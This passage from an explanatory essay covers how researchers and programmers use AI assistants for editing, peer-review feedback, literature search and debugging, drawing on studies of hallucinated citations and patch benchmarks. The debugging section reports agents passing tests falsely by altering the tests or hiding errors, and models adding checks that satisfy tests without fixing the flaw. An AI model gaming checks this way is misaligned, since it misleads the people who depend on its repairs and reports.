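Another objection is that AI editing makes everyone's prose alike. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) warns that AI revision steers second-language authors towards American English.

Published papers show a similar trend. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words held steady. Uses of the phrase "existing methods often" rose tenfold, although the collection grew by only two thirds. Other changes in the field may explain part of this, but editing that deletes caution would reduce hedges in this way without adding assertive words.

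Defenders can reply that scientific prose was already formulaic, and that readers lose little when one methods section resembles another. Uniformity also depends on how people use the tool. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 55 of 100 participants could use an assistant to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who let it write much of the text found the result less creative and less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with it as people who had no assistant. Those who mainly asked for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI. Participants chose how much help to take, so some of the difference may come from differences between the people themselves.

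### Criticism of an argument

The largest experiment on AI feedback to expert writers covered peer reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read each review alongside the submitted paper. It looked for vague remarks, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional language, and did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore its comments, which the papers' authors never saw.

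The team randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The system gave no feedback on 3,521 of the selected reviews, mostly because they were already good, so this comparison slightly overstates the effect. With those reviews included, reviewers updated at least 22% of the selected reviews, more than twice the control rate.

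One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer decided to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead.

Two researchers compared old and new versions of 100 updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. The writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest. Across all reviews, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

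Authors who want criticism of their drafts need comments on the substance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The correct AI criticisms were more often important than the best human reviewer's.

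An author would therefore have to reject about one in six AI criticisms. Many of the wrong ones came from poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions or from losing track of material in long papers, and an author is well placed to recognise both errors. A reviewer who relies on an assistant to judge someone else's manuscript knows the work less well, so the criticisms are harder to check.

Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before they submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report that 35% of the ICML authors who answered a survey, and 12% of those at STOC, said the tool had found theoretical problems that took more than an hour to fix. One author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months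 and required changes to seven or eight pages. But only 65% of respondents at ICML and 56% at STOC found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors answered the survey for fewer than one in five of the reviewed papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

### Finding errors

A tool that searches a manuscript for errors can miss real ones or report errors that aren't there. To measure how often it misses errors, researchers need papers whose errors they already know.

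Jayaram and colleagues used real errors from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a collection of papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. Other researchers have planted errors in sound papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted errors in five AI papers, and separately had people check what their tool reported in published work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, partly by deleting information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in recent preprints, and also ran each system on clean copies to count false alarms.

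| Test | Known errors | Found by the best system | Reported errors that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI papers | 60% | 17% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematics and computer science | 90% | not measured |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% | 13% |

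The only result on real errors is from Google's tool, which found 26 of 29 errors (90%) in equations and proofs. A single call to the underlying model found 16. The tool splits a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones. Someone had already caught all 29 errors, so the result can't show how well the tool finds mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that authors make, and some may not be errors at all. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inspected 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be valid.

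How an author words the request makes a large difference to how many errors an assistant finds. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 37% when given detailed instructions. Claude Code's share rose from 29% to 61%, and with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran scripts to recompute the numbers instead of only reading the paper and replying. An author who types "any mistakes?" into a chat window can expect results nearer the lower figures, although models newer than those in the table probably do better.

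False alarms are rare overall but common in mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the mathematical errors that systems reported in the clean papers through a module of their own reviewing tool, which uses computer algebra. By this check, 30% of the leading systems' reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Reports of mathematical errors are also among the most laborious to check. The false-alarm rate doesn't reflect how many comments a system makes. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the other 441 comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but an author would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find out.

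Together, the systems found 93 of Litvak's errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A careful reviewer might notice, because experienced readers know what such a paper should contain.

A clean report can also mislead an author into checking less. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts contain one serious error each and a tool finds 70% of these errors. It catches 28 and misses 12. If it raises no false alarms, it reports no serious errors in 72 drafts, and one in six of those still has one. The risk is lower than the original 40%, but an author who then skips the final read-through loses some of that benefit.

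### Disclosure

Medical journal editors' guidelines ask authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter and the manuscript, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025). Many authors don't disclose it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a count by He and Bu for early 2025, in which about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey, researchers reported that around half of their AI use was undisclosed, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025).

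Disclosure is more common at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and 96.5% of those statements mentioned editing. But 95 submissions carried an identical statement that AI was "solely focused on improving the linguistic quality of the paper". Authors who copy a statement may not have considered how the assistant changed their own paper.

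People who disclose AI use are trusted less, according to research cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, so they have an understandable reason not to mention it. Software can't reliably identify AI-edited text either. In a test in *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), one detector attributed 17 of 100 original abstracts to AI. After AI models had polished the abstracts, it attributed between 13 and 25 of 100 to AI, depending on the model.

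Authors who don't disclose that an AI assistant edited their text have a good argument if it only corrected commas. Such edits change no claims, so they give readers no reason to trust the text less, and few people would think to declare a spellchecker. The argument fails if the assistant also made a claim more certain by removing a "may", and an author who didn't compare the versions can't know whether it did.

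### Separating language from judgement

Language work and scientific content are only partly separate, not entirely separate as the copied ICLR statement assumes. An author can leave articles, spelling and verb agreement entirely to an AI assistant. But causal verbs, hedges, quantifiers such as "most", and numbers express the author's judgement of the evidence, and they appear in the same sentences as the grammar mistakes.

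The author can still keep that judgement by asking for marked changes instead of a clean copy and reading those words in particular. Comparing 40 changed sentences that state a result, at 15 seconds each, takes ten minutes. If the author asks the assistant to make the whole paper flow better, it will change nearly every sentence, and the author will have to compare the two versions line by line. Rewriting a paper is often not routine by the definition used here, although correcting its grammar is.

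Authors who work in a second language gain the most from editing but may find half of this check difficult. They know how the study was designed but may not sense that "indicates" is stronger than "hints at". They could ask the assistant to list every changed claim in their first language, but they would then rely on a model to spot the changes, and three of Kaliutau's four checkers did this dependably only when given a checklist.

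On papers with several authors, the person who polishes the text may not have run the analysis. A colleague who accepts the edits without knowing how the data were produced is in the same position as a hired copy-editor, so whoever ran the analysis should check any edits to the results.

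## Exploring literature, ideas and unfamiliar code

Experts who use an AI assistant to explore have not yet committed to a source, question or approach, unlike an author who asks for proofreading and has already decided what the text claims. A bad suggestion should therefore do little harm, because the expert can drop it. But the expert must be able to tell that it is bad, and cannot evaluate options the assistant never suggested.

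In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, mostly academics, work with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the editor. They saw two modes of use. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to look for options. The participants spent 105 minutes with Copilot in acceleration and 249 in exploration.

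Programmers who are accelerating already know what the code should look like, so they can quickly see whether a suggestion is right. Participants who were exploring didn't have that knowledge, so they read suggestions line by line and looked things up in the documentation.

The distinction between accelerating and exploring also applies to other kinds of work. A historian is accelerating when looking for the publication details of a half-remembered book, and exploring when asking what has been written about a subject.

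### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant for the twenty most relevant papers on whether a common blood-pressure drug slows memory loss. Two of the papers it lists do not exist, and it leaves out the decisive one, a large trial in which the drug made no difference.

Looking up a title takes about a minute, so the researcher can find both invented papers in twenty minutes. Reading the other eighteen abstracts takes perhaps another hour and shows which papers are off the subject. Neither check finds the missing trial, which is the list's most serious fault, because both cover only papers on the list. After eighty minutes the list is cleaner and the researcher probably trusts it more, even though it still lacks the trial.

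The missing trial is an omission error, so the researcher has to look elsewhere to find it. The reference lists of the eighteen real papers are an easy place to start, since any paper published after the trial will probably cite it. If the trial is newer than all the papers, this won't work, but a second search with other words or another tool might find it.

How long to keep searching depends on what the researcher plans to do next. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that an unseen paper makes a planned six-month project of 1,000 working hours pointless. The expected loss is about 50 hours, so two more hours of searching that halve the chance would save an expected 25. If the researcher only wants background for a talk, two more hours are probably wasted.

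### Why models invent references

A language model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes anything else, by producing words that are likely given its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this fails for some facts and not for others. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. They prove that a newly trained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is true, even if the training data contain no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

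Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models without web search for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different plausible titles, all wrong.

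References combine predictable patterns with arbitrary facts, so invented ones look convincing. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The listed first author publishes on the subject and has written papers with the listed co-authors. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI, a publication's unique identifier, begins like others from the same journal.

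A model with a search tool can copy a reference's details from a page it has found. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) therefore recommends checking every reference that a model writes from memory, but only about a quarter of the entries when a platform extracts information from papers in its own index. In the invented example, checking a random quarter of the references (five of twenty) would miss both fakes 55% of the time.

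Search can stop AI assistants from inventing references. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, and five of them invented no references. But a model can still misreport what it retrieves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with built-in retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

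### Invented references in papers and court filings

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only failures above the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which implies nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025 across the four collections.

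Most of the affected papers have a few fake references among many real ones, which is consistent with authors accepting an assistant's list without checking every entry. On arXiv, last authors on these papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the estimate by Zhao and colleagues with an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found far fewer invented references. The audit found 4,046 in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The audit could verify only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it missed any fake without one. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues depends on the accuracy of its baseline. Neither study proves that a language model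 wrote any particular reference, since paper mills, which sell fabricated papers, also invent references.

Both studies found that invented references were becoming more common. The *Lancet* team found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Review articles, which depend most on literature searches, had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. In computer science, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

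Naddaf and Quill worked with a company that screens references, and confirmed by hand that 65 of about 4,000 publications from 2025 cited something that doesn't seem to exist. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's publications would be affected. The company flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. But Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version. Both findings can be true if editors mostly reject bad manuscripts and seldom check the references in those they accept.

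Reference-checking software still leaves authors with much of the work. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of these but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so an author would still have to look up 68 references by hand.

Invented legal citations became notorious in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since logged 2,334 instances of invented citations in courts around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

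The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though Charlotin may add some decisions late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The counts for papers stop in early 2026 and cover work that authors drafted months before, so they may not yet show the same improvement.

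Other legal mistakes are harder to see than an invented case, which anyone can look up in a free database and find doesn't exist. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice a missing argument.

### What literature searches miss

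Measuring how many papers an AI tool misses requires a subject whose whole literature is already known. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had led a published review that identified 102 articles containing the phrase. The team asked five AI tools to find them. The best found 42 and the worst 7, and all five together found 57.

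This sounds worse than it is, since 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing. But the tools also missed important work, as each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it at length.

Access explains much of the gap. The team ran two coding agents again after logging in to a university library.

| Articles found | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 102, without login | 42 | 15 |
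| All 102, with login | 82 | 79 |
| Published before 2000, without login | 28% | 6% |
| Published before 2000, with login | 72% | 39% |
| Published from 2020, without login | 59% | 33% |
| Published from 2020, with login | 74% | 93% |

Besides subscriptions, technical barriers can keep AI tools from finding papers. One publisher's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login Claude Code found none of that publisher's 11 articles, though they are free to read a year after publication. The magazine *Weather* has only scanned images of its articles from before about 2005, which a text search cannot read, and the five tools together found 2 of 11. A researcher who knows this can guess where the missing papers are and search the older volumes separately.

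*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence. The chatbots gave 720 answers in ordinary chat mode. The average answer cited 39% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included. ChatGPT averaged 63%, Claude 37% and Gemini 17%. Of the 442 included studies, 114 did not appear in any answer.

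Larger trials were more likely to appear, and each doubling in participants raised the odds by 50%. This may not matter to a doctor who wants a quick answer, because a large trial is usually more conclusive than a small one, but someone pooling all the evidence on a treatment needs the small trials too.

Asking a second chatbot helps, but comparing the two lists can make the search seem more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. The same reasoning applies to searches. If one search finds 20 papers, another finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the second search has found half of the first one's papers. It has probably found about half of all the relevant papers too, which would mean there are about 30, including about five that neither search found.

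The counts from Liu and colleagues can be used to test this method. Claude cited 236 of the Cochrane studies and ChatGPT cited 303, with 212 cited by both, so together they found 327. The method estimates a total of 337, which would mean they missed about ten studies, but they missed 115. The estimate was too low because the method assumes that the two searches miss studies independently, and the chatbots tended to overlook the same ones.

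Deep-research agents also miss many relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 21% of the papers that expert surveys cited, and none of three newer agents found more than 25%. Developers have largely stopped some tools from inventing references, but these tools still omit many relevant ones. In the test where five of seven agents invented nothing, even the best agent missed about half of the references that experts had chosen.

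*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues against scores of this kind. Authors cite papers for many reasons besides their topic, such as to credit software they used, so a human reference list is a poor standard for what a search should return. The paper also describes a deep-research system that searches a paper's bibliography, then the bibliographies of the papers it cites, and so on. This system found roughly ten times as much of the cited literature as a keyword search did.

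That comparison is more useful for someone deciding whether to delegate a search, because an expert searching alone also misses papers. Web of Science, a subscription database that searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 on Google Scholar. A researcher who used only Web of Science would have done worse than Codex did without a login. An AI search is a good addition to an expert's own search, but it is weak evidence for claiming that no previous study has examined a question.

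### Research questions and the range of topics

Many scientists ask assistants for research ideas, or for help improving their own. An idea is easy to discard, but checking whether anyone has already pursued it takes a literature search, which can miss relevant papers. In the Spanish plume study, the team gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for future research topics. Two of the tools proposed topics close to those in the published review, which the tools had not seen. The ideas were evidently sensible, but experts in the field had already thought of them.

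Elisabeth Bik fears that scientists who take their ideas from AI may all end up working on the same popular topics. The largest study of the question, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by the sociologist James Evans and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

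Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) adds that the narrowing appeared in all six disciplines studied, and that AI work clusters where data are plentiful. That clustering has little to do with asking a chatbot for ideas. The papers go back to 1980, and a geologist who trains a model on satellite images needs many images, whoever had the idea. The team found only about 310,000 papers that used AI, under 1% of the total, so the result describes that small group better than it describes science as a whole.

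Two studies give more direct evidence that AI searches favour work that is already well known. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing invented references, the real references leaned towards productive and highly cited authors. *SciNet* (2026) tested systems that newer models have since replaced. The best system it tested retrieved under 5% of the most disruptive papers on a subject and under 2% of the most novel.

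One argument for exploring research with AI is that assistants open other fields to scientists who would never have entered them. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to combine work from many domains among AI's benefits. A chemist can describe a problem in their own terms and learn that engineers solved it decades ago under another name. A keyword search is bad at this because the chemist doesn't know the engineers' term.

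An assistant can widen each scientist's view while narrowing the range of topics that scientists cover as a group. A hundred scientists who each look into two topics of their own cover up to 200 topics. If an assistant leads each of them to look into five, but draws all its suggestions from the same fifty popular topics, the group covers at most fifty. How far this happens with chatbots is still unknown. Evans's team suggests building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, which would address the clustering around existing data but not the preference for famous papers.

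### Unfamiliar code

Programmers explore unfamiliar code when they join a project or pick up a new library. Participants in the study by Barke and colleagues used Copilot much as they would have used a web search. One said it had helped with an unfamiliar library but had not improved their understanding of it.

Scientists often work with unfamiliar code because each laboratory has its own mixture of languages and tools. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers who program with AI and interviewed 14. The researchers used assistants in place of documentation to find out which functions a library offers. Most checked the code by running it and looking at the result, and they were usually confident of catching mistakes. But their session logs contained several cases in which the assistant had introduced unintended behaviour that could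 affect their science. Some had checked the code by reading the assistant's explanation, which does not reveal a mistake that appears in both.

Invented items are less of a problem in code than in a bibliography, because a program that calls a nonexistent function usually fails as soon as somebody runs it. One of Barke's participants accepted a call to a function named "handshake", saw that it didn't exist and corrected the name within moments.

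The assistant can still leave things out. Suppose a new team member asks which files handle logins, and the assistant correctly names two of the three. The programmer changes the password rules in those two, but the third, which handles logins from the phone app, keeps the old rules. Omissions are easier to catch in code than in the scientific literature, because a codebase is all in one place. The programmer can search every file for "password" in a second, and will probably find the third file unless it uses different names.

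Assistants can also supply things a person would have left out. Another participant in Barke's study noticed that Copilot had added a check that two users of a chat program were not the same person, and said they would probably have forgotten it on a first attempt. Literature searches must offer the same benefit, since an assistant's list may include a paper the expert had overlooked.

### Exploring outside one's own field

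Experts gain the most from exploring with an AI assistant in fields they know least, but those are also the fields where they are least able to judge its answers. In their own field they can quickly spot a missing classic or a weak journal. In an unfamiliar one, they can check that a paper exists and that its abstract matches the assistant's summary, but they cannot easily tell whether specialists take the paper seriously. Sadeghi and colleagues add that newcomers may not know which questions to ask.

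The Spanish plume study shows how this goes wrong even when the search succeeds. Given all 102 articles, the three tools correctly identified the 18 substantial ones, but they also labelled between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A specialist would quickly sort the resulting reading list, but a newcomer would be left with the 18 papers that matter mixed with 34 to 66 that barely touch the subject.

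Inconsistent terminology can also mislead readers. Some meteorologists use "Spanish plume" for a stream of dry air and others for the whole weather pattern around it, so two papers can seem to disagree when they are describing different things. Gogovi also warns of the opposite error, because AI summaries tend to present real disputes as consensus. Someone who has followed the dispute would notice that one side was missing.

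How a newcomer phrases a question can also affect the answer. Liu and colleagues asked the same medical question with three different opening sentences, which presented the asker as a patient, a clinician or a researcher who reviews evidence. The researcher's version drew 43% of the included studies on average, compared with 36% for the patient's. Across all the repeated answers, 43 studies appeared only for the researcher and 4 only for the patient. An expert exploring another field can get part of this benefit by asking for what a specialist would need.

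Newcomers also tend to settle on a suggestion too early. Barke's participants examined the first suggestion closely and only skimmed the rest, and they trusted a pattern more when it recurred in several suggestions. Recurrence is weak evidence when all the suggestions come from one model, because they can share the same mistake, just as two chatbots can overlook the same trial.

Exploring outside one's field with an AI assistant can still be worthwhile. Without it, a busy chemist would often not search the engineering literature at all, and a poor lead wastes only an afternoon if nothing depends on it. Before building an experiment on the assistant's list of papers, the chemist should show it to an engineer and ask what is missing, which is the best check available. The engineer may need only five minutes to name the paper that everyone in the field knows.

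## Debugging

A bug fix is often easier to check than a literature search, because an expert can rerun a program that used to crash and see whether it still does. This makes debugging one of the best uses of an AI assistant, as long as the visible failure is the whole problem.

### From fault to repair

Programmers debug in roughly five steps. They reproduce the fault, form hypotheses about its cause, locate the cause, repair it and confirm that the repair works. An assistant in a chat window can help at every step, but it usually has only what the user pastes in, and the user has to run the program. An agent can run the program itself.

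For example, an app for booking hotel rooms might crash when a user leaves the date field empty. At first, the programmer has only a complaint that the app "keeps crashing".

Reproducing the fault means finding the actions that trigger it every time. A chat assistant can suggest what to try, such as an empty field, a past date or a date in American format, and the programmer tries each one. An agent can start the app, try dozens of inputs and write a test, such as a short program that submits an empty date and reports a failure if the app crashes. But if the crash happens only on one model of phone, or only with customer records that the agent isn't allowed to see, a person still has to reproduce it.

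A chat assistant is well suited to suggesting causes for a bug, because the programmer can ignore a bad guess without harm. It might suggest that the code calculates the length of stay from a missing date, or that the database rejects blank dates. An agent can also read the whole project and its history of changes. The programmer may know things recorded in neither, such as that customers began complaining on the day a supplier changed its calendar.

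Finding the cause takes more than reading the error message, which shows only the line where the program stopped. Here that line calculates the length of stay, but the mistake is in the form, which should not have accepted a blank date. A chat assistant that has seen only the failing line will probably suggest changing that line. An agent can print values while the program runs and trace the blank date back to the form. It can also search old versions of the program. If the crash first appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 changes, testing the middle version shows which half contains the cause, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the change in at most ten tests.

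The fix may be a single line, but several different fixes would stop the crash. The form could require a date, default to tonight, or show prices for the whole month. The best choice depends on what hotel guests want. A chat assistant can write any of the three for the programmer to paste in, while an agent edits the files directly and will pick one unless told which to use.

To confirm the repair, someone runs the test that failed and then the project's other tests, in case the change broke something else. A chat assistant can only explain why its repair should work, while an agent can run the tests and try again if one fails.

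### What a passing test proves

A test that failed before the repair and passes afterwards reduces the checking time, *c*, to a few seconds, because the programmer can see that it passes without understanding the repair. Failed attempts also take little of the programmer's time, because the agent redoes the work. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, an agent that can try five times will succeed 92% of the time. The real figure is lower, since an agent that has misunderstood a fault tends to misunderstand it again.

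An agent that retries until the test passes may stop at an attempt that hasn't fixed the bug. Suppose that 40% of attempts at an ordinary bug fix it, 5% pass the test without fixing it, and the rest fail. One pass in nine is then false. On a harder bug, where only 10% of attempts fix it and 5% still pass falsely, one pass in three is false. Passing the same test is therefore much weaker evidence of a repair on a hard bug, where the programmer is also less likely to notice that the repair is wrong.

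The agent may cause a false pass by changing the test or adding code that ignores the error. Often the test covers too little. For example, a test that submits an empty arrival date will pass even if an empty departure date still crashes the app.

Some faults appear only occasionally, for example when two users book the same room at the same moment. If a fault occurs in one run out of 100, the unrepaired program passes 99% of the time. Even 300 clean runs in a row would leave some doubt, because an unrepaired program has a 5% chance of passing them all.

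Tests help least when a program runs to the end but produces a wrong answer, because nobody writes a test for a fault that nobody has noticed. A fix can turn a crash into this kind of fault.

### A repair that changes the answer

Suppose a clinic has treated 1,000 patients for back pain, and a researcher wants to know what share had recovered after six months. The researcher's script turns each entry in the "recovered" column into a 1 or a 0 and takes the average. It crashes because the entries are blank for 300 patients who missed their six-month appointment. The researcher pastes the error message into an assistant, which suggests a line that removes the rows with blanks. The script now runs and gives a recovery rate of 60%.

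That is correct for the 700 patients who came back, of whom 420 had recovered. But suppose most of the other 300 were still in pain and had gone to another clinic, and only 60 had recovered. The true rate is then 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

The repair succeeds as debugging because the script no longer crashes, but it replaced an obvious fault with one that is hard to notice. A rate of 60% is plausible, so running the script and looking at the output, which O'Brien found to be the usual check among scientists, would not reveal the error.

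The new fault is an error of judgement about which patients to count, which the researcher can't correct from the code alone. If the clinic had lost a random box of forms, removing the blank rows would be reasonable. If the missing patients had stayed away because they felt better, 60% would be too low. Without knowing why the entries are blank, the researcher can say only that the rate lies between 42%, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 72%, if all of them did. Phoning a random 30 of them would narrow this range. If six had recovered, the estimate for all the patients would be 48%.

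The assistant may well have mentioned that its line removes rows, but someone who only wants the crash to stop can easily skip that sentence. It is safer to ask for a script that prints how many rows it read and how many it used. A researcher who sees "1,000 read, 700 used" is likely to ask about the other 300. The researcher could also write a test with a small table of patients and the correct recovery rate, but would first have to decide how to count the blanks.

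### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

The usual measure of how well models repair real bugs is the share of their patches (sets of code changes) that pass a project's tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from the histories of real software projects, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models have improved further since. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports record scores on a range of benchmarks for the two models, which came out in November.

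But OpenAI also audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the task description. Others are so limited that they accept incomplete fixes. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so a score of 80% must include some passes on broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

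Software projects also require more than passing the tests. In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compared maintainers' decisions with the test results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches that AI models had written for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

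The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much the decision depends on the reviewer, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

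Reviewers rejected patches for reasons that varied in seriousness. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the code harder for the next person to read but does no immediate harm. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. Newer models made more of the milder mistakes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches hardly changed, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

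METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also more than a year old.

More recent evidence shows a gap remained in mid-2026. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. That score is weak evidence of how models handle everyday bugs, and stronger models have appeared since.

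Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,000 changes that agents proposed to real projects and found that agents had the most trouble with fixing bugs and making programs faster. Some proposals were rejected for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the code, such as reviewers abandoning them or somebody having already submitted the same change.

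Security flaws are a hard test of repair because attackers will look for anything the patch missed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not otherwise change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the attacks, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the results are probably worse than they would be for typical bugs.

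### Security flaws and the people who sort them

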